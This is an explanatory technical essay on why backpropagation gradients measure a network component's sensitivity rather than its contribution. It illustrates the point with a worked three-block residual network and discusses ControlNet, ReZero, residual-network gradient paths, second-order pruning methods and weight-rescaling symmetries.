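# Why a backpropagation gradient does not measure a component's contribution to a neural network

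## Neural networks as functions, and the gradients backpropagation computes

Backpropagation is the algorithm that computes how a neural network's error would change if one of the numbers inside the network changed slightly. The result is a gradient, which training uses to adjust the network. A block can have the largest gradient in the network even if deleting it would leave every output unchanged. This makes it hard to treat the gradient as a measure of a layer's importance, as many researchers do.

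Blocks of this kind exist in working systems. Zhang, Rao and Agrawala (2023), in *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, introduced ControlNet, an extra branch that lets a user steer a finished image generator with a sketch or a depth map. They join the branch to the generator through layers whose weights all start at zero. At the first training step the branch therefore adds exactly zero, and the generator behaves as it did before. Training gets going all the same. *Generative Models* (2026) gives the reason: the gradient of a zero weight depends on what enters the layer, not on the value of the weight. (It also depends on how the error responds to what leaves the layer, but the weight's own value does not appear as a factor.)

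*ReZero is All You Need* (Bachlechner, Majumder and colleagues, 2020) describes a network in which each block multiplies its result by a single trainable number, a gate, that starts at zero. The blocks therefore contribute nothing at first, and the untrained network returns its input. The gate has a non-zero gradient from the first step, which overstates the block's contribution. All the other weights in the block start with a gradient of zero, because changing them cannot affect the output while the gate is zero. Those zeros match the block's contribution only by accident, since they would be the same if the weights already computed something useful.

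*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) observes that work on pruning (shrinking a network by deleting parts of it) and on interpretability treats components with large gradients as functionally important, even though the size of a gradient measures sensitivity to changes in the weights, not direct contribution to the output. A component is any part of a network whose role is in question, from a single weight to a whole layer. Part of the problem is the word "importance". *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* (Abbes, Islah and colleagues, 2026) points out that it covers both how much a model depends on a layer and how much training changes that layer.

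### Layers, weights and residual blocks

A neural network is a function composed of simpler functions called layers. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. The first layer turns this list into another list, the second layer transforms the result, and so on until the last layer produces the output, which might be one score for each kind of animal the image could show. A typical layer multiplies the list it receives by a table of numbers, its weights, and then applies a simple non-linear rule, such as replacing every negative value with zero. An entry in one of the intermediate lists is often called a neuron, and its value is called an activation. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed as the input varies.

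A trained network's input-output map is the function it computes from inputs to outputs. It involves no labels or measure of error. Everything nearer the input than a component is upstream of it, and everything nearer the output is downstream. A forward pass computes the output for one particular input, and the activation values in that pass are the operating point. A non-linear layer's response to a small change depends on the operating point. For example, the rule that zeroes negative values passes on a small change in a positive number but blocks a small change in a negative one.

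Most large networks today consist of residual blocks, which He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, introduced to solve a problem with depth. On the ImageNet image-classification benchmark, their ordinary 34-layer network made more errors than their 18-layer one (28.54% against 27.94%), and its error was higher on the training images too. This should not happen, since the extra layers could in principle just copy their input. Training did not find that solution. He and colleagues therefore let each block compute an addition to its input:

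y = F(x) + x

Here x is the block's input, y is its output, and F is the part with weights. If the weights in F go to zero, y becomes an exact copy of x. With this change the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03%, below that of its 18-layer counterpart. He and colleagues also found that F generally adds only a little to x in trained blocks. A block that leaves x unchanged is the limiting case of this tendency, and the design makes that case easy to reach.

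### Derivatives and the backward pass

Training requires a single number, the loss, that measures how wrong the network is. A loss function computes it by comparing the output with a target, the answer the network should have given. A common choice is half the squared difference between the two, where the half makes the derivative with respect to the output equal to output minus target.

The derivative of one quantity with respect to another is the limit of the ratio of their changes as the changes shrink towards zero. If the derivative of the loss with respect to a weight is 2, then raising the weight by 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.002. The derivative does not determine the effect of changing the weight by 1 unless the loss is a linear function of the weight. A layer has many inputs and many outputs, so its derivatives form a matrix, the Jacobian, with one row for each output and one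 column for each input. If a layer only multiplies its input by a weight matrix, its Jacobian with respect to that input is the weight matrix.

The chain rule finds the derivative of a result with respect to an earlier quantity by multiplying the derivatives of the steps along each path between them, then adding the products. For a stack of layers, this means multiplying their Jacobians. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) works through the function y = ln(a) + ab − sin(b) at a = 2 and b = 5. The forward pass computes ln 2 = 0.693, then 2 × 5 = 10, then sin 5 = −0.959, and so y = 11.652. The backward pass finds the derivatives for both inputs in one sweep, starting at y, whose derivative with respect to itself is 1. The input a affects y along two paths, through the logarithm (local derivative 1/2) and through the product (local derivative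 5, the value of b), so its derivative is 5.5. The input b also has two paths, through the product (local derivative 2) and through the subtracted sine (local derivative −cos 5), so its derivative is 2 − cos 5, about 1.72.

Backpropagation is this procedure applied to a network and its loss. Its great advantage is speed. According to Baydin and colleagues, computing a full gradient by the backward method takes less than six times as much computation as evaluating the function once, and typically two to three times as much, however many weights there are. Estimating the gradient by nudging one weight at a time and rerunning the network takes at least one additional run for every weight, and large models have billions. In their benchmark on a physics formula with 43 variables, the backward method took about twice as long as evaluating the formula itself, while nudging took almost 26 times as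 long. Baydin and colleagues trace the method through control theory in the 1960s and several later reinventions, before Rumelhart and colleagues made it famous in 1986.

This efficiency depends on differentiating a single scalar. For a network with a thousand outputs, differentiating all of them would take a thousand backward passes. So whoever runs backpropagation has to choose which scalar to differentiate. The derivative of the loss with respect to an activation or a weight is a loss gradient. The derivative of a chosen output, such as the score for "cat", is an output gradient. The same algorithm computes both, but only the loss gradient involves the target.

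The two readings of a gradient are easy to confuse. In their survey, Baydin and colleagues correctly describe the derivative as the contribution of the change in a variable to the change in the output. Without both uses of the word "change", the phrase would describe the contribution of the variable to the output, which is a different quantity that the backward pass does not compute.

### Why training needs the loss gradient

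The loss gradient shows which small change to the weights would lower the loss. A weight with a positive derivative should go down, and one with a negative derivative should go up. Among all steps of the same very small length, the one directly against the gradient lowers the loss the most. Gradient descent, the basic training method, takes a small step in that direction, recomputes the gradient at the new weights, and repeats.

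How much a step achieves follows from the gradient too. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Block-Coordinate Performance via Cross-Curvature*, write out the effect of one step in which all the blocks of weights move at once:

new loss = old loss − η‖g‖² + (η²/2) gᵀHg + terms of order η³

Here η is the step size, g is the list of all the weight gradients, ‖g‖² is the sum of their squares, and H holds the second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes as the weights change. For a small enough η, the first correction dominates. Since ‖g‖² is a sum over weights, it can be divided among the blocks. A block whose squared gradients sum to 9 accounts for nine times as much of the expected improvement as a block whose squared gradients sum to 1. A large gradient therefore does indicate a large contribution to the next reduction in the loss. This division holds only to first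 order, because H contains terms that couple one block to another.

The formula does not include a block's current contribution to the network, and training does not need it. If backpropagation returned each component's current contribution instead, the zero-weight layers in ControlNet and the gates in ReZero would all receive a value of zero and never change. They learn because the gradient measures how a small change to them would affect the loss. Conversely, at a minimum of the loss every weight gradient is zero, even for weights the network cannot do without, because no small change to them would reduce the loss further.

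### A network of three blocks

A very small network is enough to make these distinctions concrete. One number x passes through three residual blocks. Each block multiplies its input by a single weight and adds the result to that input, so an activation h becomes h + wh, or h(1 + w). The whole network is

y = x(1 + w1)(1 + w2)(1 + w3)

with x = 1, w1 = 2, w2 = 0 and w3 = 0.5. The forward pass runs as follows.

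| Block | Weight | Enters | Block adds | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

The activations are 1, 3, 3 and 4.5, and these values are the operating point. The output exceeds the target of 4 by 0.5, so the loss, half the squared error, is 0.125.

Block 2 has no effect on the output for any input, since the input-output map is y = 4.5x with or without it. Yet its weight has the largest loss gradient of the three, because making w2 slightly negative would shrink the output towards the target faster than an equal change to either of the other weights.

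The network has no practical use, since three multiplications in a row are equivalent to one. He and colleagues also saw no advantage in residual blocks with only a single layer inside. But the network's simplicity makes its gradients easier to study. Bachlechner and colleagues use a similar network for this purpose, a chain of L identical blocks that multiplies the input by (1 + αw)ᴸ, where α is the gate. Here each block has its own weight, so that the blocks can be compared.

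### Gradients with respect to inputs, activations and weights

"The gradient" of a network can mean derivatives with respect to three different things. A single backward pass computes all three, which may be why writers often don't say which one they mean.

The gradient with respect to the input describes how the loss, or a chosen output, would change if the input were slightly different and the network stayed fixed. For an image, this gradient has one value per pixel and applies only to that image.

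The gradient with respect to an activation describes the response to a small change in that activation, with everything upstream left unchanged. *First Attentions Last* (2025) uses this kind of gradient to study transformers, the architecture behind current language models, in which units called attention heads move information between positions in a text. The paper treats the size of the gradient at each block's attention output as an importance score and finds that the first block scores highest. As a check, it then removes the attention from one block at a time. Removing it from the first block damages the model's predictions by far the most, which agrees with the gradient score.

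Training uses weight gradients. *CascadeFormer* (2026) adds up the size of each layer's weight gradients over many training steps and uses the layer's share of the total to capture its "overall contribution during training". It measures functional importance separately, by the drop in performance when the layer's contribution is removed. Ye's gradient score also uses weight gradients, averaged over 50 batches of data and scaled for the number of weights in each component, since larger components would otherwise tend to score higher just because of their size. Every example uses the same weights, so the gradient for a batch combines the gradients of its examples, and gradients with opposite signs can cancel.

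A component's weight can have a large gradient even when the gradient at its input activation is zero. Take a layer without a shortcut that computes wh. The derivative of its output with respect to w is h, and with respect to h it is w. If w is zero, the weight can still have a large gradient, but the layer passes no gradient back to the components upstream. This happens in ControlNet's copied branch at the first training step, when the zero-weight layer at the branch's exit can learn but the weights behind it cannot yet. A residual block computes h + wh instead, so the derivative with respect to w is still h, but the derivative with respect to h is 1 + w. An idle block, where w is zero, therefore passes the gradient back unchanged. In block 2 of the example, the loss gradient is the same at the activation entering the block and the activation leaving it, while the loss gradient of w2 is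 three times as large because the activation entering the block is 3.

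## Why the gradient at a layer depends on the layers after it

In the three-block example, the loss gradient is the same on both sides of block 2 because the backward pass multiplies it by the block's Jacobian, which is 1 for an idle block. The backward pass multiplies by the Jacobian in the same way at every layer, going from the layer's output to its input. The gradient at a layer's output therefore includes the Jacobians of all later layers but not the layer's own.

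### The backward recursion

Let hₖ be the output of layer k in a network with layers 1 to n. The network's input x is h₀, and its output y is hₙ. Let gₖ be the gradient of the loss with respect to hₖ, written as a row vector, and let Jₖ be the Jacobian of layer k with respect to its input.

Suppose that hₖ₋₁ changes by a very small amount d. The output of layer k then changes by Jₖd, and the loss changes by gₖJₖd. By the definition of the gradient at hₖ₋₁, the change in the loss is also gₖ₋₁d. The two expressions agree for every small d, so

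gₖ₋₁ = gₖJₖ

The backward pass starts with gₙ, the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output (output minus target in the example), and applies this rule one layer at a time. Applying the rule as far back as the output of layer k gives

gₖ = gₙ Jₙ Jₙ₋₁ ⋯ Jₖ₊₁

The last factor in the gradient at layer k's output belongs to layer k + 1. The layer's own Jacobian, Jₖ, enters only at the next step of backpropagation, in the gradient at the layer's input. Anyone who reports "the gradient at layer k" therefore needs to specify whether they mean the gradient at its input or its output.

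In *There and Back Again*, Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) study backpropagation methods for finding the parts of an image that matter to a classifier. They split the network into the layers before a target layer, the target layer, and a "head" that contains everything after it, including the loss, so the gradient at the target layer's output is the gradient of the head. For networks made of residual blocks, Abbes and colleagues call the product of the later layers' Jacobians the propagator, because it converts a small change in one layer's output into a change in the network's final activation. The propagator doesn't include what the layer adds to its input, so their formula for the effect of removing a layer needs a separate factor for it.

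### The gradients of the three blocks

Each block in the example multiplies its input by 1 + w, so its Jacobian is a single number: 3 for block 1, 1 for block 2 and 1.5 for block 3. The output exceeds the target by 0.5, which is the loss gradient at the output of block 3. Going back through block 3 multiplies this by 1.5 and gives 0.75 at the output of block 2. Going back through block 2 multiplies it by 1, so the gradient at the output of block 1 is also 0.75. The backward pass multiplies by block 1's factor of 3 only when it goes back to the network's input, where the gradient is 2.25.

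The weight gradients take one more multiplication: the loss gradient at the block's output times the activation that enters the block.

| Block | Multiplies its input by | Loss gradient at its output | Activation entering | Loss gradient of its weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 3 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |

Block 1 triples the signal and block 2 leaves it unchanged, yet the gradients at their outputs are equal. This is because block 2 is the only thing between those two points. Block 3 has the smallest gradient at its output because no block follows it to enlarge the error.

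The idle block has the largest weight gradient, three times that of block 1. Lowering each weight in turn by 0.01 confirms the order of the gradients, reducing the loss by about 0.021 for w2, 0.015 for w3 and 0.007 for w1.

Rebuffi and colleagues deliberately use idle layers like block 2. They imagine taking a trained classifier, inserting a layer that multiplies every activation by 1, and asking how training would change the multipliers. The layer doesn't change the forward or backward pass, but its multipliers still have gradients. The gradient at each position in the image is the activation times the loss gradient at that position, and these products give a map of the positions that matter. Since the layer contributes nothing to the classifier, its gradient can only reflect the place where it was inserted.

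### How earlier layers affect the gradient

Earlier layers can still influence the gradient gₖ, but in a chain of layers they do so only through the activation hₖ. If block 1 returned 3 for every input, the loss gradient at its output would still be 0.75, because the later blocks would receive the same activation as before. Most changes to an earlier layer do alter hₖ, however, which can change both the later Jacobians and the output error.

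The Jacobians change because the backward pass evaluates them at the activations that the upstream layers produce. *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning* (2020) gives the Jacobian for a network that alternates weight matrices with a nonlinear function. This Jacobian includes the function's derivative at each later layer, evaluated at that layer's weights times the incoming activation. If the function sets negative values to zero, upstream layers therefore help determine which neurons in a later layer respond to small changes.

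The three-block network can't show this because its blocks are linear, so their Jacobians are the same at every operating point. Suppose instead that block 3 computes h + 0.5 × max(0, h). The activation entering it is 3, so its Jacobian is still 1.5. If w1 then changes from 2 to −2, the activation leaving block 1 becomes −1, block 3 adds nothing to it, and block 3's Jacobian drops to 1. The output gradient at block 1 also drops from 1.5 to 1, although the weights of blocks 2 and 3 haven't changed.

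The output error can have a much larger effect. In the original linear network, raising w1 from 2 to 7 makes block 1 multiply its input by 8. The output becomes 12, which is 8 above the target. The output gradient at block 1 is still 1.5, the product of the Jacobians of blocks 2 and 3, but the loss gradient there rises from 0.75 to 12. Lowering w1 to 5/3 instead makes the output equal the target, so every loss gradient in the network is zero.

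When the network has a single output, its error multiplies all the gradients in a backward pass by the same number. For a single input, the error therefore affects the size of these gradients but not their ranking. With w1 at 7, the loss gradients at the three block outputs are 12, 12 and 8, in the same proportions as 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5. In a batch, examples with large errors count for more, and in a network with many outputs, the pattern of errors across the outputs also matters. An output gradient doesn't depend on the error, because its backward pass starts from 1 instead, but it still depends on the operating point.

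Weight gradients depend on earlier layers more directly, through the activation that enters the layer. If w1 is again set to 7 and the target is moved from 4 to 11.5, the output is still 0.5 too high, and the loss gradients at the block outputs are still 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5. But the activation entering blocks 2 and 3 is now 8 instead of 3, so the gradient of w2 rises from 2.25 to 6 and the gradient of w3 from 1.5 to 4. The gradient of w1 stays at 0.75, even though block 1 is the block that changed and now enlarges the signal far more than before.

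In a block with several layers, "downstream" also includes the later layers of the same block. The weights inside a ReZero block therefore start with a gradient of zero, because the gate that comes after them starts at zero.

### A published claim that goes too far

Mishra and Arunkumar (2021), in *Front Contribution instead of Back Propagation*, omit all of these qualifications. They state that the training update for the first layer's weights is a function of the weights in the later layers and does not otherwise depend on the first layer. They infer that the first layer is a redundant variable, and therefore propose an algorithm that folds the learning of each layer into the next until only the final layer has weights left to train.

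Their own supplementary derivation contradicts the premise. It uses a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons that replace negative values with zero, and one output. When the first hidden neuron is active, the gradient of its first weight is

(output error) × w5 × x1

and when the neuron is inactive, the gradient is zero. Here w5 is the weight from that neuron to the output, and x1 is the first input. Only w5 comes from a later layer. The output error depends on the hidden activations, which the first layer computes, and the first layer's weights also determine whether the neuron is active.

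The gradient of a weight can change with the weight's own value, even when the later weights and the target stay the same. Suppose both inputs are 1, w5 is 1, the other hidden neuron has no connection to the output, and the target is 1. If both weights into the first neuron are 1, the output is 2 and the gradient of the first weight is 1. Raising that weight to 2 makes the output 3 and the gradient 2. Changing it to −2 instead switches the neuron off, and the gradient becomes 0.

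As evidence, Mishra and Arunkumar report a test on XOR, a logic task in which the answer is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Their method's outputs differ from backpropagation's by less than 10⁻¹⁵. This agreement doesn't support the claim of independence, because the correction they add to w5 contains the inputs and the first layer's initial output. They also find that, with several inputs, computing the correction requires storing the entire input sequence, which would be unnecessary if the later weights already held all the information needed.

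Their claim is true of the derivative of the output with respect to the first hidden neuron's activation, which is w5 and contains no upstream quantity, but it is false of the gradient of the loss with respect to a weight.

### Residual networks and the number of later blocks

In a residual network the product of Jacobians can be rewritten as a sum, which makes the effect of a block's position easier to see. A residual block computes F(x) + x, so its Jacobian is the identity matrix, which leaves a signal unchanged, plus the Jacobian of F. Write Aₖ for the Jacobian of F in block k. One step of the recursion is then gₖ₋₁ = gₖ + gₖAₖ, and repeating it gives

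gₖ = gₙ + gₖ₊₁Aₖ₊₁ + gₖ₊₂Aₖ₊₂ + ⋯ + gₙAₙ

In *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) derived this decomposition to explain why very deep residual networks can be trained. The first term is the gradient at the output, which reaches every block through the shortcuts without passing through any weights. Each of the other terms passes through the weights of one later block and then follows the shortcuts back. They conclude that the gradient does not vanish even when the weights are arbitrarily small. The other terms could cancel the first, but He and colleagues consider this unlikely because it would have to happen for every example in a batch.

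This property is very useful for training, but it also means that a block can have a large gradient while hardly changing its input. If the weights in every block are close to zero, each block returns almost exactly its input, but the gradient at every block is still close to gₙ, which can be large if the output is far from the target.

In the three-block network, Aₖ is the weight of block k. The loss gradient at the output of block 1 is 0.5 from the shortcuts, plus 0 through block 2, plus 0.25 through block 3. At the output of block 2 it is 0.5 from the shortcuts plus 0.25 through block 3, and at the output of block 3 it is 0.5. The gradient at block 1's output has the most terms because two blocks follow that block, and it does not depend on what block 1 does to its own input.

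*CascadeFormer* calls the number of terms the gradient fan-in, and its experiments compare this count with measured gradients and removal effects. The paper counts terms at a block's input, so the count includes the block's own term. In an eight-block network, the fan-in falls by one per block, from nine at the first to two at the last. Some networks also attach losses to their intermediate layers, and each of these losses sends further terms back to the blocks before it. By the paper's formula, these losses raise the first block's fan-in in a 16-block network from 17 to 137, while the last block's stays at two.

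A gradient with more terms is not necessarily larger, as *CascadeFormer* acknowledges. In the example, the gradient at block 1's output has three terms and the gradient at block 2's output has two, but they are equal because the extra term passes through the idle block and is zero. An extra term can also reduce the total. If w3 were −0.5 instead of 0.5, the gradient at block 1's output would be 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is smaller than the shortcut term of 1 alone.

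A layer's position limits how large its gradient can be. Abbes and colleagues use the fact that if no block's F can enlarge a small change by more than a factor of β, the propagator can enlarge it by at most a factor of 1 + β for each later block. With β at 0.1, the gradient at a layer with 50 blocks after it could be up to about 117 times the gradient at the output, compared with 1.6 times for a layer with five blocks after it. These are upper limits, so an early layer may still have a small gradient.

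Multiplying out all the brackets divides the gradient more finely, into paths that either cross or skip each later block. The 110-layer network that He and colleagues trained has 54 blocks of two layers each, which makes 2⁵⁴ paths, or about 18 quadrillion. The most common paths cross half of the blocks and are 54 layers deep. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, found that most of the gradient in a 110-layer network comes from shorter paths, only 10 to 34 layers deep.

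A path's contribution to the gradient shrinks at each block it crosses if the Jacobian of F is small there. Suppose every crossing multiplied the signal by 0.25. Paths that cross 11 blocks, or 22 layers, would then make up the largest share of the gradient, even though far more paths cross 27 blocks. According to *On residual network depth* (2025), residual networks avoid vanishing gradients because short paths dominate, so the gradient does not have to pass through the full depth.

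Kaiming He and colleagues weakened the shortcuts to test their role. If every shortcut halves the signal, the first term of the sum halves at each block, and over 54 blocks it falls to about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ of its original size. Changing the later shortcuts can therefore almost eliminate this part of an early block's gradient without changing the block itself. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, their ordinary 110-layer network had a test error of 6.61%. With halved shortcuts the error was above 20%, which they recorded as a failure. Halving the output of F as well reduced the error to 12.35%. This last network also had a higher error on its training images than the ordinary one, so they attribute the damage to difficulty in training.

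The sum is exact only if nothing alters the signal on the shortcuts. The original design sets negative values to zero after each addition, so the sum is approximate there, including in the experiments with weakened shortcuts. Later, He and colleagues moved this step inside F, which makes the sum exact except at the few blocks that change the size of the activation. They used this design to train a 1001-layer network to an error of 4.62% on CIFAR-10. The shortcuts in the *CascadeFormer* transformers also carry the signal unchanged, so the sum applies to them directly.

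### The derivative in the other direction

The chain rule also gives the derivative of an activation with respect to the network's input, and here the roles of upstream and downstream are reversed. *Derivatives and inverse of a linear-nonlinear multi-layer spatial vision model* (2016) writes the derivative of a multi-stage model as the product of the Jacobians of its stages, each of which in general depends on the point of evaluation. Stopping the product at layer k gives

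dhₖ/dx = Jₖ Jₖ₋₁ ⋯ J₁

This forward derivative contains the Jacobians of the layer itself and of all the layers before it. Later layers cannot affect it, because they do not change the activations at which these Jacobians are evaluated. It does not depend on the target either.

| Position | Derivative of the activation with respect to x | Derivative of y with respect to the activation |
|---|---|---|
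| Network input | 1 | 4.5 |
| After block 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| After block 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| After block 3 | 4.5 | 1 |

Raising w1 to 7 changes the forward derivative after block 1 from 3 to 8 and leaves the output gradient there at 1.5. Raising w3 instead changes the output gradient and leaves the forward derivative at 3. With the original weights, the product of the two at each position is 4.5, the derivative of the whole network. In a wider network, each neuron has its own product, and the products across a layer add up to the derivative of the output with respect to the input. Conductance, an attribution method, multiplies the two derivatives in this way along a path from a reference input.

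Even together, the two derivatives may not show what a block does. Suppose block 2 added 5 to its input instead of 0. Its Jacobian would still be 1, so every entry in the table would stay the same, but the output for x = 1 would be 12 instead of 4.5.

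## How a gradient can change while the network's function stays the same

If block 2 added 5 to its input, the network would compute a different function with the same derivatives. A network's output for each input can also stay the same while its gradients grow, shrink or change order. Changing the target changes the loss gradients in this way, and scaling some weights up and others down to compensate changes both the loss gradients and the output gradients.

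### The output error in every loss gradient

When the loss is half the squared error and the network has one output, every loss gradient contains the output error as a factor:

loss gradient = (output − target) × output gradient

Only one of the two factors, the error, depends on the target. Giving the same example a different target therefore changes the loss gradients but not the network's input-output map, so the gradients are not a property of that map.

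In the three-block network, the output gradients of w1, w2 and w3 are 1.5, 4.5 and 3. With the original target of 4, the loss gradients are half as large. With a target of 4.5, the error is zero and so are all three loss gradients. With a target of −95.5, the loss gradients are 150, 450 and 300. In all three cases the network computes y = 4.5x, and block 1 triples its input.

The same factor appears in classifiers. A classifier usually converts its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, and its loss, the cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct class. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry et al., 2018) shows that the derivative of this loss with respect to each score is the predicted probability minus the label, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. By the chain rule, these differences enter the gradient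 of every weight in the network.

Suppose a network classifies images as cat or dog, and the correct answer is cat. If the network assigns 50% to each class, the derivatives of the loss with respect to the cat and dog scores are −0.5 and 0.5. If it assigns 99% to cat, they are −0.01 and 0.01, and all the gradients earlier in the network are 50 times smaller, provided the scores respond to the weights the same way in both cases. Changing the label to dog leaves the network's output at 99% cat, but the derivatives become 0.99 and −0.99, and every loss gradient becomes 99 times as large.

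Loss gradients are particularly misleading for components that help the network get an answer right. When a network chooses between two answers, a probability of 99% for the correct one corresponds to a gap of about 4.6 between their scores (logits). If a single attention head supplies the whole gap, removing the head would lower that probability to 50%. The head's loss gradient is still small, because the prediction is already almost perfect.

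Measuring how the loss changes when a component is removed, instead of using the gradient, does not fully solve the problem. If the target is 3.75, the output of 4.5 is 0.75 too high, and the loss is 0.28125. Removing block 3 reduces the output to 3, which is 0.75 too low, so the loss is still 0.28125. By this measure the removal has no effect, yet the network now computes 3x instead of 4.5x. A target exactly halfway between the two outputs would be rare in practice, but any loss that treats different errors as equally bad can stay the same when the function changes.

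### Pruning with second derivatives

People who prune networks ran into the vanishing gradient early, because they usually prune after training, when the loss is close to a minimum. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), define the saliency of a weight as the change in the loss that results from deleting it. Testing each deletion separately would have been far too slow, so they approximate the loss near the trained weights:

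change in loss = Σ gₖdₖ + ½ Σ hₖₖdₖ² + terms that couple different weights + higher-order terms

Here dₖ is the change in weight k, gₖ is its loss gradient and hₖₖ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. Le Cun and colleagues drop the first sum because the gradient is zero at a minimum. They also assume that the cost of deleting several weights is the sum of the separate costs, and that the loss is close to quadratic, which removes the last two groups of terms. Deleting weight k means changing it by −wₖ, so

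saliency of weight k = hₖₖwₖ²/2

The three-block network with a target of 4.5 is at a minimum, so the formula applies.

| Block | Weight | Loss gradient | Second derivative | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 20.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 9 | 1.125 |

Each of these saliencies exactly equals the rise in loss when that weight alone is set to zero, because the output is linear in each weight and the loss is quadratic in the output. The idle block correctly gets a saliency of zero because of the factor wₖ², even though its second derivative is the largest of the three. Ranking the blocks by curvature alone would wrongly put the idle block first, as ranking them by gradient does at other targets.

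The formula can fail away from a minimum. With a target of 3.75, the saliency of w3 is still 1.125, although deleting w3 leaves the loss unchanged. The formula omits the gradient times the change in w3, which is 2.25 × (−0.5) = −1.125 and exactly cancels the saliency.

Le Cun and colleagues tested the method on a network that recognises handwritten digits and has 2,578 adjustable weights. Deleting the least salient weights first raised the loss much less than deleting the smallest weights first. The sum of the saliencies predicted the loss well for up to about 800 deletions, or 30% of the weights. After that the predictions became less accurate, partly because the coupling between weights began to matter. With retraining, the researchers could delete about 1,500 weights and keep almost the same performance.

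Le Cun and colleagues also used saliencies to redesign an earlier network with 10,000 weights, and found that they could remove its entire second-to-last layer. Removing it made the squared error ten times as large on the training images and 50% larger on the test images, but the network misclassified slightly fewer test images. Whether the layer was useful therefore depends on the measure of error, which Le Cun and colleagues acknowledge in concluding that squared error was not the best objective for the task.

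Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, object to ignoring the coupling. In every problem they examined, the terms linking different weights were often as large as the others. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, keeps these terms and lets all the remaining weights readjust after a deletion. The saliency becomes

wₖ²/(2[H⁻¹]ₖₖ)

where H is the full matrix of second derivatives, H⁻¹ is its inverse, and the subscript picks out the diagonal entry for weight k. If H has no coupling terms, this reduces to the earlier formula.

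Hassibi and Stork trained a network with nine weights on XOR and then deleted one weight by each method. In the case they show, Optimal Brain Damage and deletion by size both removed weights the network needed, and no amount of retraining restored it. Optimal Brain Surgeon deleted a different weight and adjusted the rest so that the error stayed at zero. From other starting points, the simpler methods sometimes deleted the correct weight, but only Optimal Brain Surgeon always did. On three benchmark problems based on logical rules, it matched the accuracy of existing networks using only 10% to 38% of their weights.

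The readjustment changes what saliency measures. In the three-block network, deleting w1 increases the loss by 4.5 if the other weights stay fixed. If they can change, raising w2 from 0 to 2 makes block 2 triple its input and restores y = 4.5x, so the deletion doesn't increase the loss. Optimal Brain Surgeon therefore measures how well the other weights could compensate for a missing one. This is useful for pruning, but it is different from the weight's contribution to the current network.

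Second derivatives are also useful for activations. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds a second-order term to correct gradient-based estimates of the effect of replacing an activation.

### Rescaling the weights

The argument from the target applies only to loss gradients. A different argument covers output gradients too. It starts from ReLU, the rule that replaces negative values with zero. If λ is a positive number, multiplying the input of ReLU by λ also multiplies its output by λ. Consider a network with a single hidden neuron:

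f(x) = a · ReLU(wx)

Multiplying w by λ makes the hidden activation λ times as large, and dividing a by λ cancels this, so the output stays the same for every input. When wx is positive, however, the derivative of the output with respect to w is ax, and with respect to a it is wx. The rescaling divides the first derivative by λ and multiplies the second by λ.

| | w | a | Output at x = 1 | Output gradient of w | Output gradient of a |
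|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Rescaled with λ = 10 | 20 | 0.3 | 6 | 0.3 | 20 |

In the original network, w has the larger gradient, but in the rescaled one, the gradient of a is more than 60 times that of w. A larger λ would widen the gap without limit. The gradient with respect to the hidden activation also changes, from 3 to 0.3. Since the two networks compute the same function, that function cannot determine the sizes of these gradients or their order.

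Wide networks have much more of this freedom, because each hidden ReLU neuron can have its own λ. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues, 2026) also analyses changes that add neurons, such as replacing a neuron with several copies and dividing its outgoing weight among them. A copy with a fraction α of the original outgoing weight gets the same fraction of the original gradient at its incoming weights. If the neuron in the example is split into two, each with w = 2 and a = 1.5, the output is still 6, but the gradient of each incoming weight is 1.5 instead of 3. With ten equal copies, it is 0.3. A score that compares individual neurons by the gradients of their incoming weights therefore depends on how many copies there are.

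Transformers have similar symmetries. An attention head uses query weights and key weights to compute how much information to take from each position in the text, and the result depends on the queries and keys only through their product. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that multiplying a head's query weights and biases by c and dividing its key weights and biases by c leaves this product unchanged. The query gradients then shrink by a factor of c and the key gradients grow by the same factor, which may change a ranking of heads by gradient size. For example, if the squared gradients sum to 1 for a head's query weights and 1 for its key weights, setting c = 10 changes these sums to 0.01 and 100, so the head's total rises from 2 to about 100.

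The same method works for the weights that determine what a head reads from each position and how it writes the result, and for pairs of weights in the feed-forward layers of Llama-style language models. According to the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), standard attention allows even more changes. Each head's query weights can be multiplied by any invertible matrix and its key weights by the inverse without changing the network's function, and the same is true of its value and output weights.

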